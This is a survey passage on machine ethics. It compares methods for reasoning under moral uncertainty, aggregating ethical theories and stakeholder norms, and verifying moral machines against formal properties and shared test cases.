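Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, applies feedback on cases to an agent that learns its ordinary task by reinforcement learning. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It might knock people off the bridge into the river, and anyone who has fallen in will drown unless the agent rescues them.

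A separate reasoning module, which follows John Horty's formal theory of reasons, can contain two default rules:

```
δ₁: someone is in the water   → rescue them
δ₂: someone is on the bridge  → do not push them off
```

If the agent cannot meet both obligations, a priority between the rules determines which one it follows. Other components then carry out that obligation. A technique called shielding can block moves that would push someone, and the agent can learn by trial and error how to rescue someone.

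The agent learns these rules from a moral judge. If it passes a drowning person and carries on with its delivery, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the rule. It can learn the priority in the same way. The judge could be a group of people with a stake in the system, so the method doesn't depend on professional ethicists. In the prototype, however, the judge is a rule-based program. Dargasz reports that the agent learned the priorities in the program's feedback and acted on them, but these initial experiments don't test whether human judges would give consistent feedback.

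Dargasz suggests that an agent that had learned to put rescue first would arguably be justified in pushing one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would disagree, since the person pushed might drown instead. They could at least identify the priority they object to and give the agent different feedback.

The total reward a reinforcement learner collects, called its return, is the usual measure of its performance but would be a poor measure of its ethics. Calculating it requires assigning numbers to a drowning and to a push, and those numbers already settle how the two compare. Dargasz notes that using rewards to instil ethical behaviour tends to align with consequentialism, because it judges actions purely by their outcomes. A return also can't distinguish an agent that turned back because someone was drowning from one that reached the person by luck. As future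 work, Dargasz lists ways of evaluating such agents by their reasons instead of their outcomes.

### Experts who disagree, and unfamiliar cases

Agreement with experts is hardest to get on the dilemmas where it matters most. In the ethical Turing test, the most contested domain was whether to reconsider a refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx handles. The MedEthEx team had chosen biomedical ethics in 2006 partly because they thought ethicists agreed more there than in other areas of applied ethics. By 2014, Anderson and Anderson thought a machine was unlikely to face this dilemma alone because it was so sensitive, and they were encouraged by the clearer consensus in the other three domains.

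Systems also cannot always leave contested decisions to people. When ethicists disagree about whether a car should take over from its driver, leaving the driver in charge still produces one of the two disputed outcomes.

The 17 dissenting answers were all minority opinions, and the learned rules do not represent them. A value-based argumentation system could treat the dissenters as another audience and report what follows from their ranking. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a clause might one day be given a degree of certainty, perhaps based on how large a majority agreed on its training cases. GenEth can also help locate the source of a disagreement by showing whether the ethicists see different features, assign them different degrees or weigh them differently. The ethicists still have to resolve the disagreement themselves, and whether such disputes have a correct answer is a separate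 question.

The rules can also fail on cases unlike those in the training set, even when every expert would agree about the answer. Suppose a driver has swerved out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control would score, say, 2 higher on staying in lane, 2 lower on autonomy and 2 lower on avoiding harm. The first alternative in the driving rule makes taking control preferable, but if the actions are compared in the opposite order, the third alternative makes leaving the driver in charge preferable. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other. None of the six training cases set staying in lane against a person's safety, so nothing led the program to limit the first alternative. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything a car might do and expect further cases to refine the rule.

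The MedEthEx rule would need similar care outside its original dilemma. Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether it works for other dilemmas involving the same three duties. The rule's second line is satisfied by an action that scores 1 lower than the alternative on nonmaleficence, 3 lower on beneficence and 1 lower on autonomy, so an action that is worse on all three duties would supersede the better one. This cannot happen in the original dilemma, where the two actions always differ by at least 2 on autonomy, so a test confined to that dilemma would not reveal the problem.

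## Weighing ethical theories when none is certain

A designer who programs a system to put duty before utility may be only 60% confident that duty matters more. Under this strict ranking, the system will still follow duty in every conflict, as if she were certain, even when the duty is minor and the loss of utility is enormous. The alternative is to weight every plausible theory by how likely it is to be right.

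Philosophers call her situation moral uncertainty. They call the degree of confidence in a theory its credence, which is a number between 0 and 1. The most influential proposal, by the philosopher William MacAskill, treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Each theory gives each action a score, called its choiceworthiness, and the system picks the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

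EC(a) = Σₜ c(t) × t(a)

Here c(t) is the credence in theory t, t(a) is the score that t gives to action a, and the credences add up to 1.

Suppose theory A has credence 0.9 and gives act x a score of 10. Theory B has credence 0.1 and gives x a score of −1000. Both give doing nothing a score of 0. Then

EC(x) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1000) = 9 − 100 = −91

and the system does nothing, although the designer is 90% confident that x is better. Theory B would still settle the matter if its credence were only 0.01.

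This is the problem of fanaticism, where a theory that almost nobody believes can determine the decision if its scores are extreme enough. The result for x is not obviously a mistake, since someone who is 90% sure that a mushroom is safe would be sensible not to eat it. But the same arithmetic works at any credence above zero, even one in a million.

### A formal definition of fanaticism

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. In the right room, a person has collapsed and will die without help. The left room has four registered residents, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. Under its utilitarian theory, the robot should choose the left room, where the expected number of people saved is two. Under its deontological theory, it should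 choose the right room, because it has a duty to save someone it knows to be in danger.

| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right. Szabo and colleagues object that it ignored the theory that nearly all its stakeholders support. Many people would also save the person they could see, so the example is better evidence that the robot's way of deciding is flawed than that it chose the wrong rescue.

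In one formal model, a group of theories is dominant if it ranks actions the same way on its own as all the theories do together, while the remaining theories on their own would rank them differently. A method of combining theories is k-fanatical if, for any starting set of theories and actions, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that become dominant. A method that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is called "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager.

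Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian by constructing a theory whose scores are divided by its own credence, so that the credence cancels out in the formula. They space the scores so widely that the other theories cannot change the order. Maximin, which picks the action whose lowest score is highest, is also Pascalian.

They propose two replacements. The k-trimmed mean takes the scores for each action, discards the lowest as long as the theories behind them have a total credence of at most k, does the same with the highest, and averages the rest. The highest median uses the score in the middle, with at most half of the credence above it and at most half below. For act x, the four methods give these results:

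| Method | Act x | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | −91 | 0 | do nothing |
| Maximin | −1000 | 0 | do nothing |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | 10 | 0 | x |
| Highest median | 10 | 0 | x |

The trimmed mean resists added theories only up to a total credence of k. If B's credence rose from 0.1 to 0.11, the method would keep B's score and x's overall score would fall from 10 to −101.1. The median is not k-fanatical for any k below 0.5, but it ignores all other theories once one has more than half the credence. A theory with credence 0.51 that ranked x slightly higher than the alternatives would prevail even if all the others classed x as an atrocity. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise.

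"Not fanatical" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. A method qualifies if there is at least one case in which no low-credence theory can control the decision, and the proofs use a case with a single original theory and two actions. In other cases, a low-credence theory can determine the choice when the system uses the median. Suppose two theories, each with credence 0.49, score an action at 10 and −8 respectively, a third with credence 0.02 scores it at −1, and all three score doing nothing at 0. The action's median score is −1, so the system does nothing. Without the third theory, the system would have acted, and expected choiceworthiness would favour acting with or without that theory.

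The trimmed mean has a fault that Szabo and colleagues do not discuss. It can choose an action that every theory considers worse:

| Theory | Credence | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.5 | −100 | −99 |
| T2 | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| T3 | 0.1 | −110 | −98 |

With k = 0.1, the method discards T3's score for the first action because it is the lowest, and the remaining scores average −56. For the second action, T3's score lies between the other two, so the method keeps it and the average is −59.3. The method therefore ranks the first action higher, although the second scores higher under all three theories. The printed definition does not rescale the remaining credences to add up to 1, but without rescaling the first action gets −50.4 and still ranks higher. Trimming exactly the same share of credence from both ends for every action, and splitting a theory's credence where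 necessary, would prevent this.

These methods rest on proofs and the rescue example. They have not been tried on a working robot or compared with people's judgements. The approach is also only partly logic-based, because it represents theories as numbers, and Szabo and colleagues do not specify where the numbers come from. A logic program could supply some of them, as Berreby and colleagues' act-utilitarian module does when it computes a total weight for each action. But their code of conduct returns only "permissible" or "impermissible", so somebody would have to decide how many points an "impermissible" verdict is worth. Once the numbers are set, the calculation is explicit and engineers can prove things about it.

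Szabo and colleagues measure the credence in each theory by how widely a society supports it, which is different from how likely the theory is to be true.

### Scores without a common unit

All four methods compare one theory's numbers with another's. Dividing theory B's scores by 1000 still leaves B ranking doing nothing above x, but it changes EC(x) to 9 − 0.1 = 8.9, so the system performs x. Unless there is a reason to prefer one of B's scales to the other, the choice between x and doing nothing is arbitrary.

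Szabo and colleagues assume that all the scores are already on one scale. They object to the alternative of rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, because this would erase real differences in how much is at stake under each theory. International law, for instance, forbids torture whatever the consequences.

The difficulty can remain even without uncertainty. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that ethicists could agree with full certainty on which values matter and how to combine them, and still be left with several permissible formulas. More confidence in the values would not determine how much of one to trade for another.

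Voting needs no common unit because it uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options. If each theory gets votes in proportion to its credence, x wins by 0.9 to 0.1, whether B scores it at −1 or −1000. But voting ignores how much better or worse one option is than another, which is what made caution about the mushroom sensible. A theory on which x is slightly better counts as much as an equally credible one on which x is a catastrophe.

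With three or more options, voting has further problems. Suppose theory A, now with credence 0.6, ranks Ana's options as ambulance, neighbour, wait. Theory B, with credence 0.4, ranks them as neighbour, wait, ambulance. Give each option 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, multiplied by the credence:

- ambulance: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- neighbour: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- wait: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

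The robot calls the neighbour. If waiting were not on the list, the ambulance would win by 0.6 to 0.4. Waiting therefore changes the outcome even though neither theory ranks it first, which matters when a planner selects the options. Comparing the options in pairs would avoid this here, but when no theory has a majority, pairwise votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

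No voting rule avoids all such problems. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, recall the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule can meet three modest conditions together: it respects unanimous preferences, it does not let one voter dictate the result, and its ordering of two options does not depend on a third. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its particular model of rankings, many well-known voting rules are suitable, and a designer can cite a rule's properties to justify a decision. However, this justifies only the procedure, and the theories it combines may still be bad.

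A moral parliament might recover some of what voting loses. Imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to its credence and bargain over many decisions, so a theory's delegates could concede small matters in exchange for support where they foresee disaster. This requires comparing stakes only within each theory, across decisions. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to aligning AI systems and suggest ways of testing it.

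### Where aggregation enters a machine's reasoning

A moral machine has to combine other inputs besides ethical theories. Baum and Slavkovik divide its reasoning into three stages. Moral evaluation identifies the relevant factors and determines how good or bad each option is. Moral assessment sorts the options into permissible and impermissible, and moral decision selects one. The system combines values during evaluation, but it may have to combine rival theories or possible situations at any stage. If several people have a say in the final selection, it must also combine their preferences.

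Their example is a content moderator that must decide whether to remove a post containing the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl".

| | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | favourable | neutral | unfavourable |
| Keep | unfavourable | favourable | favourable |

A rule that requires two favourable factors permits keeping the post but not removing it. A rule that rejects any option with an unfavourable factor permits neither. If the designer judges each option by a single decisive factor, history for removal and nudity for keeping, both options are unfavourable. The facts and the relevant factors are the same each time, so the choice of rule for combining them is itself a moral one.

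Some of Baum and Slavkovik's formal conditions need revision. They require that a single value stays unchanged when nothing is added to it, and that adding something good always raises the total. No rule can meet both conditions on the bounded scales they suggest, such as 0 to 1, because a value of 1 can't rise. Their formula for combining theories is expected choiceworthiness extended to uncertain situations, so it is also prone to fanaticism and also needs a common unit.

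Baum and Slavkovik mainly argue that a designer can't avoid moral theory by asking people what they want and combining the answers. Somebody still has to choose whom to ask, how to record the answers and which rule to apply. In Ana's case, it matters whether the company that owns the robot gets a vote. Some decisions arguably shouldn't be put to a vote. Here Baum and Slavkovik use the economist Amartya Sen's condition of liberalism, under which certain matters are for the individual to decide. If a phone's owner wants it to block nudity, other users' opinions are irrelevant. Ana's refusal of help may be such a matter, though Sen proved that no rule can always satisfy both these rights and other attractive conditions.

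Baum and Slavkovik's argument builds on earlier work by Seth Baum, who is not the Baum who wrote with Slavkovik. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that designers must make these choices at the start and cannot leave them to the machine. He adds that other approaches face similar questions, such as whether to count future generations. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), he warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias the systems that follow them. Baum and Slavkovik's paper is conceptual. They use the photograph to show how their categories apply, but they did not build a system.

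### The Jiminy advisor

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) describe a component, Jiminy, that uses argument to look for an agreement among stakeholders, meaning the people and institutions concerned. They reject majority rule and any fixed ranking of the stakeholders. Jiminy represents each stakeholder by a set of norms, whatever theory lies behind them. Regulative norms state what ought to happen, constitutive norms state what counts as what, and permissive norms create exceptions.

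The Jiminy chains facts and norms into arguments. A conflicting fact, classification or permission overrides an argument for an obligation. Arguments for obligations have equal priority with one another.

In the running example, a company registered in Norway makes a smart speaker. The speaker collects its users' data and detects signs of a grave danger to society.

| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
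| The law | The speaker should comply with the law. A company doing business legally in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data-protection regulation. |
| The user | A device that collects data should protect privacy. A device that finds a grave threat should report it. |
| The manufacturer | A device that finds a grave threat should collect data without permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there. |

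The Jiminy tries three methods in order. It begins by pooling the arguments that each stakeholder can make alone. The definitions then leave two acceptable positions: protect privacy, or collect the data and report the threat. (The model treats protecting privacy as incompatible both with reporting and with general compliance with the law.)

If a dilemma remains, the Jiminy pools the norms themselves. The manufacturer's norm about registration now connects with the law's norm about the GDPR, producing an argument that neither norm yields alone. This creates a third position, in which the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat. The other two positions survive, with GDPR compliance added to the first, so the choices have improved but the dilemma remains.

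If argument fails to resolve the conflict, the Jiminy applies its own norms about whose view takes precedence in which circumstances. One such norm might put the law first when lives are in danger, which would presumably favour the third position. Somebody has to write these norms, so the method still needs a ranking, though only for unresolved conflicts. The stakeholders may also disagree about whether lives are in danger, and the Jiminy would have to settle that dispute before applying that norm.

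An earlier version relied more on a ranking of values. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, consider a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. Argument alone leaves two positions, one for alerting the police and one against. They then assume a ranking with legality at the top. Under their "democratic" principle, one set of values prevails over another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value ranked at least as high. Legality ranks above every value on the other side, including responsibility, privacy and autonomy, so the home calls the police. Under their "elitist" principle, the two positions tie. The 2023 article drops the fixed ranking because the stakeholders may not agree on one.

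Liao and colleagues support the later design with the smart-speaker example and formal proofs. Because the example's norms are only illustrations, neither the example nor the proofs are evidence that real manufacturers, users and regulators would accept the design's recommendations as agreements. Like value-based argumentation, the mechanism can justify a recommendation by listing the objections and the arguments that defeat them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) suggests that this may make decisions easier to explain to people.

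The stakeholders also have to anticipate which situations are morally sensitive. If the facts do not match the conditions of any norm, the machine runs its ordinary program without consulting the Jiminy. Liao and colleagues reply that the law has the same limitation and that people can amend the norms when a new problem appears.

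## Testing systems against general properties

In the points vote on Ana's options, the robot calls the neighbour if waiting is on the list and the ambulance if it isn't, although neither theory ranks waiting first. We can suspect a fault in the method without knowing which call is right, and this is the best argument for testing moral machines against general properties. People may agree on conditions that any acceptable system should meet even if they never agree on the answer to a dilemma. An engineer can then try to prove that a system meets those conditions in every case it could face, whereas a comparison with expert judgements covers only the cases the experts were asked about.

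Dennis and Fisher use the trolley problem to motivate this approach. Slight changes in how the problem is presented lead to large changes in people's judgements, and many versions have no generally agreed answer. Engineers therefore can't verify a system by checking that it always gives the correct answer, and must prove something else about it.

### Ethical principles as filters on plans

Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, propose fifteen such properties and prove which of five ethical principles satisfy them. They use the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions that dates from the 1950s. A situation is a history of actions that begins from an initial situation s₀, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A fluent is a fact that actions can change.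 Each fluent F has an axiom of this form:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ gives the conditions under which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ gives the conditions under which it makes F false. For example, a person is injured after an action if the action injured them, or if they were already injured and the action did not heal them.

An ethical principle is a function EP that takes the set Π of available plans and returns the permissible ones. It may return several plans or none. Write g(π) for the goodness of the state in which plan π ends, and g(∅) for the goodness of the initial state. The five principles are all consequentialist:

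- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no available plan is better, so g(π) ≥ g(π′) for every π′ in Π.
- Hedonism permits a plan if it leaves things better than they were at the start, so g(π) > g(∅). (Philosophers more often use the word for the view that only pleasure is good in itself.)
- No New Harm forbids a plan that ends with a harm that was absent at the start, unless every available plan ends with it.
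- Remove Harm forbids a plan that ends with a harm that was present at the start, with the same exception.
- Harm Avoidance forbids a plan that ends with any harm, old or new, that some available plan would avoid.

### The fifteen properties

Limarga and colleagues take eight of the properties from the literature on ethics. They adapt the other seven, marked here with an asterisk, from social choice theory, which studies how groups and individuals select from a set of options. These are the main ones:

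| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential Equivalence | if π ∈ EP(Π) and state(π) = state(π′), then π′ ∈ EP(Π) | Plans with the same final state have the same status |
| Maximal Welfare | if π ∈ EP(Π) and π′ ∈ Π, then g(π′) ≤ g(π) | No available plan is better than a permissible one |
| Beneficence | if π ∈ EP(Π), then g(π) > g(∅) | Permissible plans improve on the start |
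| Harmlessness | if π ∈ EP(Π) and harms(π′) ⊆ harms(π), then π′ ∈ EP(Π) | If a plan is permissible, so is one that ends with the same harms or fewer of them |
| Consistency Preservation* | if Π ≠ ∅, then EP(Π) ≠ ∅ | If there are plans, at least one is permissible |
| Chernoff* | if Π′ ⊆ Π, then EP(Π) ∩ Π′ ⊆ EP(Π′) | Removing other plans never makes a permissible plan impermissible |
| Aizerman* | if EP(Π) ⊆ Π′ ⊆ Π, then EP(Π′) ⊆ EP(Π) | Removing impermissible plans never makes another plan permissible |
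| Arrow* | if Π′ ⊆ Π and EP(Π) ∩ Π′ ≠ ∅, then EP(Π) ∩ Π′ = EP(Π′) | If some permissible plan remains after removals, no remaining plan changes status |

Independence applies Chernoff's formula to any other set of plans, including a larger one, so a plan's status can't depend on the alternatives. Aggregationism requires that if a plan is permissible, every plan at least as good is too. Under Positive Responsibility, only the facts that a plan newly makes true can affect its status. Under Negative Responsibility, only the facts that it leaves true can. Iteration, Cut and Sen are further consistency conditions. Cut, for example, is Chernoff limited to cases where only impermissible plans are removed.

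The results are as follows:

| Property | Utilitarianism | Hedonism | No New Harm | Remove Harm | Harm Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential Equivalence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximal Welfare | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Aggregationism | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Independence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Beneficence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Positive Responsibility | no | no | yes | no | no |
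| Negative Responsibility | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Harmlessness | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Consistency Preservation* | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Aizerman* | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Iteration*, Cut*, Chernoff*, Sen*, Arrow* | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Limarga and colleagues see two uses for these results: checking whether a program implements the theory its designer intended, and helping a designer choose a principle for a particular setting. For example, a supposedly utilitarian module that fails Maximal Welfare either contains a mistake or follows another theory.

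They have not proved that any set of properties singles out one principle. For utilitarianism, this is easy to prove when the number of plans is finite. Maximal Welfare requires a principle to admit only the best plans, Aggregationism requires it to admit all of the best plans if it admits one, and Consistency Preservation requires it to admit at least one plan. Once someone has defined goodness, only the utilitarian principle meets all three requirements.

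The result for Positive Responsibility holds only if each harm is a single fluent. The definitions don't state this assumption, and they let any sentence count as a harm. Suppose gas is leaking and the harm is "gas is leaking and a flame is lit". One plan stops the leak and then lights the stove, and another only lights the stove. The only fluent that either plan newly makes true is "a flame is lit", but No New Harm permits the first plan and forbids the second.

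### A robot that may not evacuate

In Limarga and colleagues' running example, a fire breaks out on the top floor of an office building. A robot can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department, in any combination and order. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them first. In the model, damage to the building is a harm from the start, and the robot can remove it only by extinguishing the fire first.

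No New Harm requires the robot to evacuate first, because injury would be a new harm. Remove Harm requires it to extinguish the fire first. Harm Avoidance requires both, which is impossible, so it permits no plan. EP(Π) is empty although Π is not, which violates Consistency Preservation.

The example also violates Aizerman. Without a fire extinguisher, all the robot's plans leave the building damaged, so the damage no longer counts against any of them, and Harm Avoidance permits every plan that begins with evacuation. If someone then gives the robot an extinguisher, evacuating the employees becomes impermissible. People can agree that this is a fault even if they disagree about how much damage would justify an injury.

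Hedonism permits nothing in this example either. Nobody is injured at the start, so if goodness is the number of uninjured employees, even a perfect evacuation brings no improvement. A better baseline would be what happens if the robot does nothing.

Limarga and colleagues suggest that Consistency Preservation may be less compelling in ethics than in social choice, because every available plan may sometimes be wrong. This is reasonable for a system that only judges plans. A system that chooses actions, however, needs either Consistency Preservation or a separate rule for cases where no plan is permissible, because a robot in a burning building has to do something, even if that is standing still.

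### Properties of the mechanism and of its rules

Dennis and Fisher sort the properties from their own work into two categories. The first concerns whether a program implements its method of ethical reasoning correctly. Often this means proving that it always selects the least unethical option, as in the check on the robot that follows Asimov's laws. The second concerns whether the designer has identified the right ethical rules, which engineers test with specific scenarios. Examples include the model checking of the aircraft's forced landing and the requirement that the smart home evacuate in every fire.

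Dennis and Fisher compare the two categories to the traditional distinction between verification (building the system correctly) and validation (building the correct system). The categories also correspond closely to conformance and adequacy, although a scenario can only show that rules are adequate if people agree on what should happen in it.

They use the smart home to argue against relying only on values elicited from the people affected. Residents would probably have approved both of its numbers, +10 for safety and −1 for having the lights on. The home refused to evacuate because of how these numbers combined with the conditions for double effect, and asking residents about their values would not have revealed this.

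The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print has two further faults. Double effect also requires that an action's intended consequences not be bad, but the model lists the lights being on, which carries the energy cost, as intended. At least one intended consequence must also be good, but the model doesn't list safety, its only outcome with a positive value, as intended. The repair they favour, which moves the energy cost to a later effect, would fix the first fault but not the second. Repeating the check after the repair would expose the remaining fault, which a reader could easily miss.

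Dennis and Fisher would like the same properties to apply to systems that learn their ethics from data. Current methods may not be able to formally prove that such systems satisfy these properties, but testers can still search for violations. Dennis and Fisher offer the categories as a first step and call for a more systematic effort to identify the properties a moral machine should satisfy.

Some of Limarga and colleagues' properties fit the first category because they test whether a program implements a particular theory. The Chernoff property fits neither category well. A tester can apply it without knowing which theory the designer chose and without an agreed answer to any scenario. Properties like this are therefore the most useful when people disagree.

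### Checking fuzzy rules against an expert standard

Dyoub and Lisi's fuzzy-logic method combines verification and validation. Verification checks for the structural errors described earlier. For validation, domain experts write a reference model, called a referent, in the same language as the system, and the researchers compare the two.

In Dyoub and Lisi's case study, a care robot's patient refuses her medicine. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, sorts each rating into fuzzy sets such as "high" or "good", and derives her risk of physical harm. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again now if it is high. The six original rules expand into twelve simpler ones, and Dyoub and Lisi found no missing, circular or redundant rules in the expanded set.

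Validation also showed that the system had ignored the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. The experts' referent included these consequences and a rule that used them. The revised system therefore accepts a refusal only if both the immediate risk and the long-term consequences are low.

The researchers then compared numerical results. In this method, the truth of a rule's conclusion is the truth of its least true condition multiplied by the certainty of the rule. In the first test, "severity is high" was true to degree 0.9, "mental condition is bad" was true to degree 0.8, and the rule had certainty 0.9. The truth of "risk is high" was therefore

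min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72

which exceeded the experts' threshold of 0.7. In the second test, the experts expected "try again later" to exceed 0.7, but Dyoub and Lisi calculated 0.64 and concluded that the system still contained errors.

The referent may be wrong. By this stage the system's rules had the same certainties as the experts' rules, so the experts' own rules don't produce their target value. The calculation also omits a step, because 0.64 is only the truth of "risk is low", and the next rule's certainty of 0.8 reduces the result to about 0.51. A referent therefore needs to be checked for consistency before it is used as a standard.

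A system can also agree with its referent and conflict with other experts. MedEthEx accepts the religious patient's fully autonomous refusal of an antibiotic. In Dyoub and Lisi's system, high severity and a good mental condition give medium risk, so the robot would try again later, and the referent has the same rules. The case study assesses only the risk of physical harm, so the patient's autonomy matters only as far as her mental condition reflects it. Dyoub and Lisi say a referent could instead come from laypeople or legal standards, but they leave its construction to future work. They had implemented only the risk assessment part of the system.

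### Applying properties to other people's systems

Limarga and colleagues hope that other researchers will check their own formalisations against the fifteen properties, but there is little sign of this yet. A research group's page, *Machine Ethics*, lists their paper beside a system that uses a language model to write ethical rules for planners. The abstract for that system reports the average similarity of the generated text (0.82) and the success rate of code generation (82.2%), but no properties of the resulting choices.

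Researchers have applied other kinds of general criteria to systems they did not build. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes work by Priya and Rao, who expressed requirements such as fairness and explainability in a logic of obligation and time. They used automated theorem proving to check these requirements on loan prediction and on COMPAS, a program US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. These programs make morally important predictions but don't reason explicitly about ethics.

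In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) assess three proposals for ethical reinforcement learning, using criteria from the branch of philosophy that studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" across ethics and other fields. They argue that anyone who calls a machine's behaviour moral should say which of these concepts applies and to what. They also favour systems that can explain a final verdict by the reasons for and against it.

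The first proposal, by Abel and colleagues, includes an agent that doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Its best policy is to ask a companion and then do whatever earns the reward, which Abel and colleagues consider sensible. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, if the reward defines what is moral, killing three people is morally right whenever the companion says so. They acknowledge that the example may be deliberately comic. Still, the criterion exposes an assumption that a check for the highest expected reward would miss. However, this test relies on argument and doesn't provide a proof that covers every case.

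The social choice properties can also be used to test systems from earlier sections. The points vote for Ana fails Chernoff, because removing the option to wait makes calling the neighbour impermissible. Any system that places all plans in one fixed total ranking and permits those at the top satisfies all seven properties, since removing a lower plan can't affect the top. The aircraft's rule passes for this reason, as does a program by Drechsler and Plump that counts violations at each level of priority, starting with danger to life. The program would lie to an attacker who asks where someone is, because life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50.

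The trimmed mean also passes if each theory's score for a plan doesn't depend on which other plans are available. Yet it can choose a plan that every theory scores lower than the alternative. The seven properties don't rule this out, because they concern only how verdicts change when plans are added or removed. To rule it out, a tester would have to add a property requiring the system to respect unanimous preferences.

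### What the properties leave open

A program that forbids every plan satisfies fourteen of the fifteen properties, all but Consistency Preservation, which Limarga and colleagues doubt is compelling in ethics. Most of the properties restrict only the plans that a system permits, so a system that permits nothing can't violate them. A program that permits every plan satisfies thirteen, failing only Maximal Welfare and Beneficence. Utilitarianism and Hedonism satisfy ten each, so the number of properties a system satisfies doesn't measure its quality.

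No system could satisfy all fifteen properties. Suppose the only thing Ana's robot can do is wait. Consistency Preservation then makes waiting permissible. If the robot gains the ability to call an ambulance, which is better, Independence keeps waiting permissible, but Maximal Welfare makes it impermissible. A designer who knows about this conflict can avoid promising all three properties, but she still has to decide which to give up. Independence seems the best one to give up here, since it would also forbid the sensible policy of landing on a road only when no empty field is available.

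Bad inputs can lead to bad choices even when all the proofs are correct. In one version of the fire example, Limarga and colleagues combine injuries and damage into a single measure of goodness. Utilitarianism then permits the robot to extinguish the fire first and let the employees be injured, yet it still satisfies the same ten properties. When they instead rank plans by safety first and use damage only to choose among the safest, the robot must evacuate the employees first. The properties don't favour either measure. Drechsler and Plump describe a similar problem with factual inputs. If a system's description of the world misclassifies manipulation as honest persuasion, its decision may be formally correct but still inappropriate.

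Choosing the properties is also partly a moral decision. All five principles satisfy Consequential Equivalence. A Kantian would reject this property because two plans can end in the same state even though only one of them involved a lie. A designer can meet this objection by adding a fluent that records whether the robot has lied, so the final states differ. But the designer can record any feature of a plan this way, so the property then excludes very little.

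Partial rankings can violate even Arrow, which looks like a purely logical condition. Suppose privacy, property and comfort share a level in Grandi and colleagues' planner. Plan a protects only privacy, plan b protects property and comfort, and plan c protects only property. Plan b is better than c, and a is not comparable with either, so a robot that may choose any unbeaten plan can choose a or b. If b becomes unavailable, nothing beats c, and the robot can choose a or c. This violates Arrow because c has become permissible even though a, which was already permissible, is still available. The robot's behaviour seems reasonable if the designer left the plans uncompared on purpose.

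Defenders can reply that a tester need not impose every property on every system. The tester can fairly hold a developer to Maximal Welfare if the developer claims that a program is utilitarian, and to Arrow if the developer claims that it ranks all plans. Drechsler and Plump take a similar view of priorities. Two institutions can use the same reasoning program with different priorities, and formal checks can then show what follows from each set of priorities and where it fails to decide. This makes the moral choice explicit but leaves it to the institutions. Where people agree about a particular outcome, such as evacuating a burning home, a tester can add it as a scenario property and catch errors that tests of the abstract conditions would miss.

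## Testing systems on shared cases

Most researchers test their systems on cases they chose themselves, so two systems can each pass their own tests and still be impossible to compare. Teams could instead test the same case, such as whether a smart home evacuates the residents in every fire. Dennis and colleagues argue that machine ethics needs a common set of cases because such sets have considerably advanced other areas of AI. Their examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for image recognition, and TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a library of logic problems.

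TPTP, a library of test problems for theorem provers, is the closer model, since provers also derive conclusions from written premises, as logic-based ethics systems do. Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner first released it in 1993, when developers often tested their provers on problems they had chosen themselves and written in their own notation. The library gave each problem a fixed name and stated it in a common language that software could translate for different provers. It also recorded whether the conclusion was known to follow from the premises, and rated problems by how many leading provers failed on them. Developers could report how many problems their prover solved within a time limit, and anyone could repeat the test.

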